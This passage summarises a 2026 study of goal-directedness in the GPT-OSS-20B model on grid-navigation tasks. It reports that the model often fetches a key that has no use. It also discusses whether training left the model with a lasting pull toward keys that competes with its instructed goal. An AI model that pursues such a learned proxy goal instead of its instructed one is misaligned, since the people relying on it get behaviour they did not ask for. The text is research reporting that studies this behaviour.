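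Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found signs of a competing attraction. They tested a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids where it had to reach a goal square. They could reconstruct a rough map of the grid, including the goal's position, from the model's internal activity. The model's moves mostly fitted that map, so it was doing more than reacting to one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

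The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Another grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

Keys are useful in most games that contain them, so the model may have acquired a lasting attraction to keys from its training, like the agent that learned to seek red things. Or it may have reasoned that nobody would put a key in the grid without a purpose, in which case it was still pursuing the goal in its instructions. A simple test would be to tell the model that the key opens nothing and see whether it still fetches it.
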